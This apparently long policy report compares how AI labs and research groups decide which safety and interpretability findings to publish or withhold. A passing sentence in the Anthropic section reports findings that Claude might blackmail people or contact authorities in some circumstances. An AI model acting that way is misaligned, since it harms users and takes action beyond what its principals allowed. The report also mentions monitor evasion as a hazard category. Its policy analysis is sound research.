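MIRI's secrecy rule produced less data than Clark might have hoped. In December 2020, Soares wrote that MIRI's research push, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". MIRI's later chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounts that MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, then in 2023 prioritized policy and public communication over research. MIRI had chosen an extremely hard problem and might have failed in public too, so this doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. But secrecy does make it harder for other researchers to learn from MIRI's dead ends. MIRI doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the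 rule, although it now has less research for the rule to cover.

As a model for a lab, MIRI's rule has one clear advantage over Conjecture's, because researchers don't have to recognise a hazard to contain it. The rule would hold back a dangerous result even if everyone thought it was harmless, and it would cover every kind of harm, including tampering and evasion. However, harmless results stay internal too unless somebody argues for their release. MIRI also published much less about its procedure than Conjecture did. Soares didn't say who approves a release, set a deadline, or explain how anyone could challenge a refusal.

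### Orthogonal's statement

Tamsin Leake announced Orthogonal in 2023 as a European nonprofit for theoretical alignment research, and promised "significant caution" about capability exfohazards. Orthogonal borrowed from Conjecture's policy, which Leake called a sensible precedent for sharing information internally. Orthogonal's default for sharing with outsiders would be unlisted posts, which readers can open only with the link.

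All of this is in one sentence of a post mainly about the research programme, hiring and funding. Leake didn't say which of Conjecture's rules Orthogonal would adopt, who its coordinator would be, or what would happen to someone who leaked information. The sentence is a public statement of intent, and much weaker evidence of a working policy than Conjecture's text.

An unlisted post offers weak protection, because any reader can forward the link and the organisation has no record of who knows the idea. Conjecture had advised its staff to share documents with named people rather than with anyone who has the link. An unlisted post does keep an idea away from casual readers and most search results, which may be enough for theoretical work that few people would think to look for. There seems to be no public record of whether Orthogonal wrote fuller rules or how long it followed these.

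### Would the rules work at a larger company?

None of these organisations is a frontier lab. MIRI and Orthogonal worked mostly on theory, and Conjecture was a start-up with a few dozen staff at most when it wrote its policy. Their rules show what a policy can contain, but not whether any developer of leading models has one.

A frontier lab would also have trouble copying the rules unchanged. Suppose 1,000 employees could read a finding on an internal network, and each had a 99.9% chance of keeping it secret. By Conjecture's formula, the chance that all of them kept it secret would be 37%. If only 100 of them could read it, the chance would be 90%. A large lab could therefore keep a secret about as well as Conjecture hoped to, but only by hiding it from most of its researchers, including many who could use it to make models safer.

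## What Anthropic has said about its review of publications

Anthropic has acknowledged having a formal review for information hazards. The only public description seems to be a forum comment of a few sentences from March 2023. Most of what the company has since said about withholding information concerns other things, such as its reports on the risks of its models.

### The publication rule in "Core Views"

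The comment answered a question about *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic's essay of 8 March 2023 on its strategy. In it, Anthropic divided its research into three kinds and gave a rule on publishing for only one.

| Kind of research | Purpose | Examples | Rule on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Make AI better at tasks in general | More efficient language models, better reinforcement learning | "We generally don't publish this kind of work" |
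| Alignment capabilities | Train AI to be more helpful, honest and harmless | RLHF, Constitutional AI, debate | None given |
| Alignment science | Find out whether AI is really aligned and how well the training methods work | Mechanistic interpretability, red-teaming | None given |

Anthropic said it "generally" withheld capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. This is a published rule, the strongest grade of evidence, and its stated aim is to prevent harm rather than protect the business. But the rule is only one sentence long, and "generally" allows for exceptions that the company didn't describe.

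The categories also depend on a project's purpose, whereas the hazard depends on what other people can do with the result. If an interpretability team set out to explain a fault in a model and found a cheaper way to train it, their alignment science project would have produced a capabilities result. Anthropic recognised that its categories overlap. It placed some of its honesty research on the border between the two alignment categories, and it noted that people often debate whether RLHF "really" was safety research. Anthropic believes it was, partly because Constitutional AI and other later methods depended on it. That is a good reason to count RLHF as safety research, but it doesn't settle whether publishing such a method is safe.

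Anthropic also wanted to be careful about demonstrating new abilities, even without publishing how they worked. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing it only once publicly available models had nearly caught up. In the essay's LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter suggested, with only about 30% confidence, that the delay had achieved little because OpenAI staff had heard about Claude and built ChatGPT partly in response. Another pointed out that some results depend on a clever trick that people can't learn just from hearing about the result. An interpretability paper usually does reveal the trick, since its purpose is to explain how something works.

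### The 2023 exchange

In the same discussion, a reader asked how Anthropic decides what to publish. The reader took the essay to mean that the company withholds capabilities research and publishes the rest, and thought this was too simple for two reasons.

The first argument, about RLHF, overlooks that a company can delay a model and still publish the method behind it. Anthropic had held Claude back in 2022, and much of what made Claude useful came from RLHF and a variant that uses ratings from an AI. To the reader, this suggested that the company had already withheld alignment research for fear of its side effects, and should perhaps do so more often.

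In the second, the reader pointed to Hyena, a newly announced design that drew on Anthropic's work, and suggested that more interpretability research should perhaps stay private.

Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, wrote the reply, which the forum lists among his comments. He wrote it between 8 March 2023, when the essay appeared, and 16 March, when someone linked to the reply in a question about which organisations other than Conjecture had information-hazard policies.

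Olah wrote that Anthropic doesn't consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". For each release, it weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of advancing or accelerating capabilities. It has "a formal infohazard review procedure" for difficult cases. He didn't respond to the examples of RLHF and Hyena.

This counts as an acknowledged procedure, the second grade of evidence. Olah wrote "we" and was senior enough to know. But a comment is a weaker commitment than a company document, and Anthropic could drop the procedure without amending anything it has published.

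Even so, the process Olah described makes a paper's usefulness to safety half of the decision, which goes further than the published rules of Conjecture, MIRI and Orthogonal.

### What is still unknown about the review

Olah's reply leaves out most of what someone would need in order to copy the procedure or judge it:

- **The trigger.** He didn't explain what makes a case difficult, or who decides that it is.
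- **The reviewers.** They could be the authors' own managers, a separate committee or people outside the company.
- **The criteria.** Anthropic compares benefit with risk, but nobody outside knows how much acceleration it would accept for a given gain in safety.
- **Misuse.** The only risk Olah named was faster capabilities. "Infohazard" normally covers misuse too, so the formal review may consider whether a paper would help someone strip a model's safeguards or evade a monitor, but he didn't say so.
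- **The record.** Anthropic hasn't published how many papers have gone to review, or how many of those it released, delayed, cut or blocked.
- **Appeals and expiry.** An author may or may not be able to challenge a refusal, and it's unclear whether anyone looks again at old decisions.

What triggers a formal review may matter more than the quality of the reviewers. For example, if researchers referred 60% of their hazardous papers and reviewers recognised 80% of those, the review would stop 48% of hazardous papers (0.6 × 0.8). Perfect reviewers would raise that only to 60%, because they would never see the other papers. Reviewing every paper would raise it to 80%, even if reviewers were no better at recognising hazards.

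Interpretability papers are especially likely to go unreviewed under such a trigger, because their uses are often hard to see at first. It isn't public whether anyone at Anthropic sent the induction heads paper for review, or whether the procedure existed by then.

### Is there a good reason to hide the criteria?

Olah said he gave so little detail because a full discussion of what Anthropic considers safe to publish would not be responsible. He offered to describe the process instead.

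His concern is a fair reason not to list the topics that Anthropic holds back. A list of safe topics would reveal nearly as much, since readers could infer what was missing. Examples from past decisions could reveal even more, especially if Anthropic explained why it had blocked a particular paper.

It doesn't justify hiding the procedure, such as who the reviewers are or whether authors can appeal. Even some of the criteria would be harmless to disclose in general terms. For example, the statement "We consider misuse as well as acceleration" wouldn't help an attacker identify useful findings.

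A company may have more ordinary reasons for keeping a procedure private. Someone has to check an internal document before release, critics may misread it, and a company that publishes good rules may get little credit for them. These are real drawbacks, but Anthropic has accepted them elsewhere. In March 2026, it announced in its record of changes to its safety policy that it had posted an updated version of its internal rules for reporting breaches of that policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had given staff the updated version a month earlier. Anthropic could also publish its procedure for reviewing publications, with any sensitive examples removed.

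### What employees have said since

Later accounts from staff suggest that Anthropic's researchers can publish most of what they want to. *On closed door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post about safety work that labs keep to themselves, reports answers from two unnamed Anthropic researchers. In late 2023, a prominent member of the technical staff said that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, but that it didn't publish everything. In mid-2025, a lead researcher similarly said that researchers were "generally very free to publish things", but that preparing a paper takes time and teams often "do some calculus" about whether it would be useful enough to justify the effort.

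The two accounts belong to the third grade of evidence, reported practice, and are fairly thin. The sources are anonymous, the author mostly paraphrased them, and employees have some reason to make their employer look good. But the accounts agree across more than a year, and they fit Olah's reply if teams make the routine decisions and only difficult papers go further. Neither researcher is reported to have mentioned the formal review, possibly because few papers reach it.

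The accounts differ from Olah's on one point, whether Anthropic considers commercial harm. Olah mentioned only safety benefit and capabilities risk, but the post's author came away from the first conversation with the impression that Anthropic weighs commercial harm as well as dual-use risk, and gives more weight to the reasons for publishing. If that impression is right, a decision to withhold a paper could rest partly on business grounds, and outsiders could not tell how much.

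A commenter on the post offered some support for the claim that Anthropic publishes even when this hurts its business. The commenter recalled that after the company reported that Claude might blackmail people or contact the authorities in some circumstances, many news articles attacked Claude, and thought it sad that Anthropic was being punished for its openness. Those findings were about a model's behaviour, and the harm to Anthropic was embarrassing publicity. A company might accept that and still withhold an interpretability method that a rival could use.

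Employees are much less free to talk about how Anthropic trains its models. In the discussion of *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of requests that an outside critic published in 2024, Anthropic employee Zac Hatfield-Dodds strongly supported the company's practice of not disclosing pretraining details. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said he had never seen a compelling argument that publishing these details would be good for safety overall. He was speaking for himself, so this is also reported practice, but it is consistent with the published rule on capabilities research.

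This restriction can affect interpretability research. Aoyama and colleagues showed how pretraining settings and data affect when induction heads form. A similar study of Claude would be hard to publish without revealing something about how Anthropic trained it, so Anthropic might cut or block the paper even if the finding seemed harmless. The researchers could try to repeat the result on an open model, but this would work only if the effect appears there too.

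Hatfield-Dodds also described an informal check that applies to far more than papers. He routinely shows forum comments to several colleagues before posting, and often rewrites them. To discuss AI risk in public, he has to find an independent public source for every claim and avoid any term or analogy that would hint at confidential information. He called the effort "absolutely exhausting" and guessed that it was one reason most of his colleagues seldom write online. His account suggests that the need to protect confidential information prevents some useful discussion, even when nobody formally blocks anything.

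In the same discussion, a critic complained of being told several times that Anthropic's conduct would look better to people who knew what happened behind the scenes. The critic couldn't check this and was uncomfortable with a company doing dangerous work asking people to believe it. The same complaint could be made about the publication review.

### Amodei on the urgency of interpretability

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for much more interpretability research and has shown little sign of worry about its side effects. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that could detect lying, power-seeking and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

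Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability research, and encouraged academics, independent researchers and neuroscientists to join the field. He also favoured a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Growing the field this way depends on researchers being able to read each other's results, but the main text of his essay does not discuss findings that might be too dangerous to publish or mention a review of publications.

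That omission matters because Amodei described interpretability as being in a race with capabilities, and a finding that speeds up both could leave safety further behind. He also hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, part of which they could use to make interpretability work. Chip controls don't stop a Chinese developer from reading a paper, so a published finding that made training much more efficient could shorten that lead.

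Amodei also told competitors that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially and "create a unique advantage", particularly in industries that need explanations for decisions. He presented this as a reason for them to invest in the field. The commercial plan also gives Anthropic a reason to keep its best methods to itself, and that reason was weaker in 2023, when Olah described the review.

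The essay is evidence of the chief executive's attitude, not of a policy. It suggests that Anthropic would put a high value on the safety benefit of an interpretability paper, but Amodei gave no indication of how the company estimates the other side of Olah's comparison. A review that considers only acceleration could also easily pass an overstated announcement, since overstatement wouldn't speed up anyone's training. *Asks for Anthropic* includes a request that the company avoid exaggerating its interpretability results or leaving observers too optimistic about them.

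### What Anthropic can redact from its Risk Reports

Anthropic's most detailed public rules on withholding information are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Since February 2026 the policy has required Risk Reports, which explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic has to publish one every three to six months. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, allows the company to redact a report in order to:

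1. comply with the law or a contract;
2. protect intellectual property, including details of its models and training methods;
3. protect the public by not revealing information that someone could exploit to cause harm;
4. protect people's privacy.

The list is open-ended, since the reasons "include but are not limited to" these four. Anthropic promises to keep redactions to a minimum, disclose that each one exists, and try to give a brief reason, though it warns that many will be very general. The third ground in these published rules comes close to Bostrom's definition of an information hazard. That ground would cover a description of how to evade a monitor, which Olah's reply didn't clearly cover. It less clearly covers findings that would speed up AI progress. Anthropic would probably remove an efficient training method under the second ground, as intellectual property, even if its real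 concern was that every developer would use it.

At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full report, and outsiders get some chance to check the redactions. If Anthropic concludes that a model could automate AI research and that the redactions prevent readers from judging the risk, it must give the report to at least one outside reviewer, with only legally necessary redactions. The reviewer then publishes an opinion on the report, including whether the redactions are reasonable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review and must approve the choice of reviewer.

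Otherwise, readers depend heavily on the company's own account. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports for making Anthropic more transparent, but noted that they still largely rely on self-reporting. It assessed the February 2026 version, before the trust gained its powers over outside review.

Anthropic has promised to publish Risk Reports, so it has to disclose when it leaves something out of them. It has made no such promise about research papers, and none of these rules covers research findings. Suppose its interpretability team found an internal signal that shows when Claude has detected that it is being tested. If a Risk Report relied on that signal, Anthropic could remove the details but would have to indicate that it had done so. If the team wrote a paper about the signal and the company blocked it, Anthropic would not have to tell anyone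 outside that the paper existed.

The two kinds of decision can still affect each other, because Anthropic plans to use mechanistic interpretability to help assess whether its models are aligned. A method could appear in a Risk Report before anyone has published it, or be withheld from the report because a paper about it is under review. An appendix to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes in detail how the company monitors its staff's use of its models, and includes a section on the monitoring's limitations. The company evidently doesn't consider every fact about its monitors too dangerous to share.

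Anthropic also limits what its own employees can see. In October 2024 it described plans for several clearance levels and role-based permissions, which would control access to training techniques, among other things. The 2026 policy refers to "regular-clearance" staff, so some version of this system now exists. It resembles Conjecture's lists of who may know each secret, but Anthropic presented it as protection against theft and untrustworthy insiders, and hasn't said whether it applies to interpretability findings.

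The outside review of Risk Reports would be a good model for the publication review. Anthropic could show its procedure and a sample of past decisions to an outside reviewer bound by confidentiality, who would publish an opinion on whether the company was weighing the risks sensibly. That would address Olah's objection, because the reviewer wouldn't have to reveal which findings Anthropic considers dangerous.

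## What is known of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

No other frontier lab seems to have acknowledged a review for information hazards like the one Anthropic described in 2023. OpenAI has written in general terms about publishing less for safety reasons, and Google DeepMind has confirmed that it changed its publication policies. Most of the detail about both companies comes from current and former employees, and hardly any of it concerns interpretability.

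### OpenAI's Charter

In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research at the time but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this. It also expected those concerns to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

This was several months before MIRI stopped publishing by default, and OpenAI's stated reason was to prevent harm, not to protect a business. But the clause is a prediction. OpenAI didn't say what kind of finding would be too dangerous to publish, who would decide, or what a researcher should do with one. The text is public and would receive the strongest evidence grade if it were a policy, but as a prediction it shows only that OpenAI had thought about the problem early on.

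OpenAI's Charter doesn't mention interpretability, and its clause on publishing is hard to apply to the field. OpenAI expected to share more safety research and less of everything else, which works only if the two are easy to separate. Most people would count interpretability as safety research, and OpenAI also promised to drive "the broad adoption" of such research. In the Charter, a researcher who had just discovered something like the induction head would find a reason to publish but no reminder to check whether the finding could help people build stronger models.

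### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on the Charter clause in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs, and feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would release a much smaller version and a technical paper, but not the full model's weights, the training data or the training code. It quoted the Charter, called the decision an experiment and said it might be wrong.

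In May it adopted "staged release", which meant releasing larger versions one at a time and looking for harm after each. The versions had 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI also named the factors it had considered before the May release:

- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model
- what part people played in producing the text
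- how likely others were to replicate and publish the model, and how soon
- evidence of real use, including experts' guesses about uses that nobody could observe
- demonstrations of what the model could do, such as writing fake product reviews
- how much people wanted the model for beneficial purposes
- advice from experts and other interested people

No frontier lab seems to have published anything this specific about how it judges a research paper. Most of the questions on the list would apply to an interpretability finding with little change, especially those about replication and beneficial uses.

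The staged release would be harder to copy. OpenAI could watch how people used one version before releasing another twice as large, but an explanation of how a model works doesn't come in different sizes. A lab could do something closer to OpenAI's other measure, giving selected partners early access. OpenAI wrote that by August four research institutions were studying the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied how easily the model's output misled people, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might use the model. OpenAI also published its legal agreement for sharing models so that other organisations could reuse it.

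OpenAI spoke to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 within six months of its announcement. When it released the full model in November 2019, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat and that determined people could replicate a model without waiting for its release.

GPT-2 is a poor precedent for interpretability in one respect, because OpenAI withheld the model but published the paper explaining it on the first day, while an interpretability team usually has only a paper to withhold. OpenAI argued in February 2019 that the technical innovations behind GPT-2 were so central to AI research that controlling research in the area would slow AI as a whole. This argument is close to the "one tech tree" view, and it would count against restricting most basic work on how networks function.

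OpenAI drew some general lessons from the episode in its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which includes recommendations on responsible publication. It also began working with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, on questions that scientists could ask before publishing. The partnership later issued a white paper, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, with six recommendations. These are voluntary and meant for the whole field, and they don't show what any company does.

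### Was OpenAI too cautious?

OpenAI now thinks it worried too much about GPT-2. In March 2025 it wrote that its approach came from expecting AGI to arrive in one sudden leap, which would justify treating even weak systems with "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who was closely involved in the release, denied that anyone had reasoned this way. He said OpenAI had released the model in stages, shared what it learned at each stage, and received thanks from many security experts (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He feared that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

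A year later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the company's view in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He called the concern about GPT-2 "obviously" misplaced in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to its present strategy of releasing systems gradually and learning from how people use them.

Altman and Brundage both have a stake in how people remember the decision to delay GPT-2. Altman is right that the model did little visible harm, but OpenAI didn't know that in February 2019, and the delay lasted only nine months. Brundage's worry applies to papers as well as models. If a company treats each harmless release as proof that its caution was wrong, its reviewers will find it harder to hold back the rare paper that could do serious damage.

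Altman's post sets out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None deals with publishing research, and he doesn't mention interpretability. He promises that OpenAI will be open about when and why its principles change, but he doesn't say whether the Charter's expectation about publishing still holds.

### Sutskever's case against openness

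The 98-page GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told a reporter that the secrecy was mainly due to competition, and that safety would become an important reason later, once models could easily do great harm (Kahn, 2023, *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*).

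Sutskever made a stronger safety argument to The Verge, in quotations reprinted by Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. He said that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so widely. He argued that open-sourcing AGI made no sense if it was going to be extremely powerful, and that this would be completely obvious to everyone within a few years. OpenAI would still share information with academic and research institutions to help develop safeguards.

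In Bostrom's terms, Sutskever was describing a development hazard. His remarks are good evidence of what one of OpenAI's most senior scientists thought, but they aren't rules. They also don't clearly distinguish between giving away a model and publishing a finding about it. Sutskever left the company in 2024.

Secrecy about architecture can hold back harmless interpretability papers, as Anthropic's secrecy about pretraining can, because reporting which layers contain a mechanism may reveal how many layers the model has.

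### The "enormous apparatus"

The best description of OpenAI's publication review comes from a former employee who, fearing retaliation, spoke anonymously to the news site Transformer. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, he recalls an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was sound. Researchers learned to avoid projects they didn't expect to get cleared.

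A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced "a much, much lower bar" than discussion of its downsides. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being fairly well shielded from commercial pressure but suspected this would be harder now. Transformer dates the tightening at OpenAI and DeepMind to around 2022.

This practice is reported by a single anonymous witness, which would normally be weak support, but later reporting on a different team fits his account. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* describes Wired's December 2025 finding that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic damage AI might do. Four people told Wired that at least two employees had left the economic research team partly in frustration. One who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message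 that the team was starting to act as the company's propaganda arm. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should still talk about "hard subjects" but was also responsible for outcomes, so it should build solutions as well as publish research.

Nobody in these accounts describes a reviewer who asks whether a paper could help people cause harm. There may be one, since the review involves so many people that the former employee could easily have never met such a specialist or not thought them worth mentioning. On the public evidence, though, the review process is not an information-hazard policy.

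Screening papers for embarrassment might even lead a lab to publish hazardous interpretability results and withhold useful ones. A communications officer would see nothing embarrassing in an equation that predicts when induction heads form, although another developer might use it to choose training settings. The same officer could easily object to a paper showing that OpenAI's lie detector fails on the company's newest model, which outside safety researchers would badly need to read.

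### OpenAI's newer rules

No newer OpenAI rule on publishing research was public by December 2026. The company has acknowledged having internal rules on confidentiality. When it defended its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, it referred to "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Without the text of those policies, outsiders can't tell whether "sensitive" refers to danger, commercial value or both.

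OpenAI has disclosed more about what outsiders may publish. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms:

1. Apollo will publish two reports, including any questions it couldn't assess.
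2. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
3. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.
4. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

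OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company can choose which of its staff the assessors speak to. "Security risks" could cover a true information hazard, such as details that could help an attacker evade a monitor. Protecting intellectual property is ordinary trade secrecy. Readers of Apollo's reports will know how a redaction affects the conclusions, but may not know which of these reasons was behind the redaction.

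The interpretability work involves Goodfire, whose researchers will use the company's own tools to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. They could learn things about unreleased models that nobody outside OpenAI knows. Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, and there seems to be no public rule on which of its discoveries Goodfire may publish.

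### Google's papers wait for its products

Google began to tighten its rules before its AI teams merged. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, Google's long-time head of AI, told his staff to hold off sharing their work with the outside world. He had previously run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, according to the Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*.

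Under the new policy, researchers could publish a paper only after Google had a chance to use its findings in products. Fox Business attributes the change partly to Google's concern that its own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. This reported practice had a commercial purpose and applied to Dean's staff, many of whom joined DeepMind's researchers in the combined Google DeepMind that April. The reporting doesn't show what rules the merged lab adopted.

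A rule like this holds papers back according to their commercial use, so a dangerous finding might be delayed for a long time if it was profitable but could be published at once if it had no use in a product. Interpretability papers often fall into the second group. It is unclear from the press reports whether managers instead read the rule as a reason to hold unprofitable papers indefinitely.

### DeepMind's embargo

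The fullest account of DeepMind's current practice appeared in the Financial Times on 1 April 2025. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former research scientists, who told it that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its lead in AI, as The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relates. The other outlets that summarised the story add these details:

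- DeepMind holds papers on generative AI for six months if it considers them "strategic", reports Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.
- Researchers need several approvals before they can publish, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).
- The company held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and also work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

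One current Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they couldn't imagine the company publishing the 2017 transformer paper today. The paper introduced the design behind nearly all leading language models today, so it may have sped up AI more than any other paper. The researcher was apparently concerned that it had helped Google's rivals, but an information-hazard reviewer would also have had reason to worry about publishing it.

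DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. Its reply, as reported, didn't confirm the six-month embargo. The length of the embargo and the reference to "strategic" papers still deserve some confidence, since seven scientists is a large number of sources for an internal procedure.

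DeepMind's reported embargo concerns generative AI that matters to Google's competition with other labs, so it probably wouldn't have applied to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Outsiders may have overestimated how much the rules cover. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a Norwegian start-up that builds AI for scientists, warned, for example, that DeepMind might no longer release something like AlphaFold.

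None of the reports mentions interpretability. The embargo would cover an interpretability paper if someone at DeepMind judged it strategic, which could easily happen with a finding that makes models cheaper to train. A paper that only explains how a model stores facts would be harder to judge, and the reviewers might well release it even though it could later inspire a better architecture.

The reported restriction on papers about weaknesses could affect interpretability more often, because much safety research shows where a model or a safeguard fails. Nothing in the reports suggests that DeepMind held these papers back to give engineers time to fix the faults, which would be a sensible reason for delay. That reason also wouldn't explain withholding a paper about OpenAI's models, which Google couldn't fix.

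A drop in DeepMind's interpretability papers wouldn't be good evidence of the embargo, since the company had announced it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic work, as Transformer noted.

### Carlini's account

Nicholas Carlini is one of the few people to criticise DeepMind's paper approvals under his own name. He studies how to attack machine-learning systems and joined Google Brain, which later became part of Google DeepMind, in 2018. In March 2025, about four weeks before the Financial Times story, he explained in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) why he was leaving for Anthropic.

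He gave two beliefs that he thought DeepMind's leadership didn't share. The first was that research on the security and flaws of machine learning should be open by default, because the field has too much to learn for any one organisation to do it alone. The second was that scientists should write papers for other scientists, without the puffery of a press release or the hedging of a legal document. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over the previous several years, and that he had managed to publish only by being willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He blamed the leadership and praised the managers he dealt with day to day.

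Carlini's post confirms that approval became harder to get, and his second complaint suggests that reviewers wanted changes to papers' wording as well as to what they revealed. The post also shows that a determined researcher could get around the rules, at least for a while. If reviewers give in to the most persistent researchers, review offers little protection against a dangerous paper, especially one by a famous author.

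But he deliberately left out the details of his internal complaints, so readers don't learn which papers ran into trouble or what reasons the reviewers gave. Some of those reasons may have been good. A paper that shows how to extract private data from a model can help attackers until the company fixes the flaw, and an information-hazard policy should delay it. He also works on security and privacy, and doesn't mention interpretability. Others at DeepMind may have been more reluctant to speak, since some UK contracts barred staff for life from criticising the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

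Carlini expected Anthropic to be more open. After more than 20 hours of conversations with its staff, he concluded that they treat safety as research to publish and model training as product work to keep private. He was describing assurances given to him as a sought-after recruit, and he admitted receiving some special treatment.

### Did the rules drive researchers away?

In August 2026 Zeki Data, a company that tracks the careers of technical staff, suggested that DeepMind's publication rules might be driving researchers away. Its figures, reported in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cover 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at 10 companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of all such hires in Europe,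 Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%.

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said this decline "coincided" with the tighter rules, and the company's researchers said the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. They made no stronger claim, and the figures wouldn't support one.

The ratio can fall because hiring slows, even if no more people leave. A lab that loses 10 people a year has a ratio of 12 to 1 if it hires 120 and 2 to 1 if it hires 20. The decline also happened over three years in which much else changed at DeepMind. Five current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they were listed. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly building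 products. Tighter publication rules were part of that change, so their effect would be hard to separate from the rest.

Comparisons with other companies also don't support the theory that strict publishing rules drive researchers away. OpenAI, whose rules are also strict, hired 5.7 people in 2025 for each one who left. Meta hired only 3, although Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, had described it as the one leading company that still shared its research openly. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 14% went to OpenAI and 25% to Anthropic, which generally keeps its capabilities research private.

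One of Zeki's figures is weak evidence that DeepMind's publication rules have driven researchers away. Specialists in large language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of new hires. The embargo reportedly targets their kind of work, but rival companies also pay most for it. Carlini's account, which covers only one person, remains the clearest evidence that the approval process has led anyone to leave DeepMind. A lab drafting its own rules should still expect strict ones to put off some researchers, but these data can't be used to estimate how many.

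### Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence, xAI and the Chinese developers

No information-hazard or publication policy had been found for any of these companies by December 2026, though there are hints about the attitudes of some.

Albergotti described Meta in February 2024 as the "lone outlier" because it published its research and let almost anyone use its Llama models. That description was an inference about Meta's practice, and it is now almost three years old. A company that publishes freely can also still block the occasional paper. Sutskever's remarks in 2023 make it likely that he would favour secrecy at Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded after leaving OpenAI, but they don't show that the company has a procedure for it.

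Alibaba's Qwen team published its work on gated attention in 2025, so any rules the company had didn't prevent it from publishing research that competitors could use to train better models.

A publication policy would give a developer less control if it releases its weights. Anyone with the weights of a Llama or Qwen model can study its internals and publish the results, as Goodfire and Bushnaq's team have done. The developer could keep its own findings private, but it couldn't prevent others from making the same discoveries.

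The table lists what is public for each developer, with Anthropic's rules and review for comparison.

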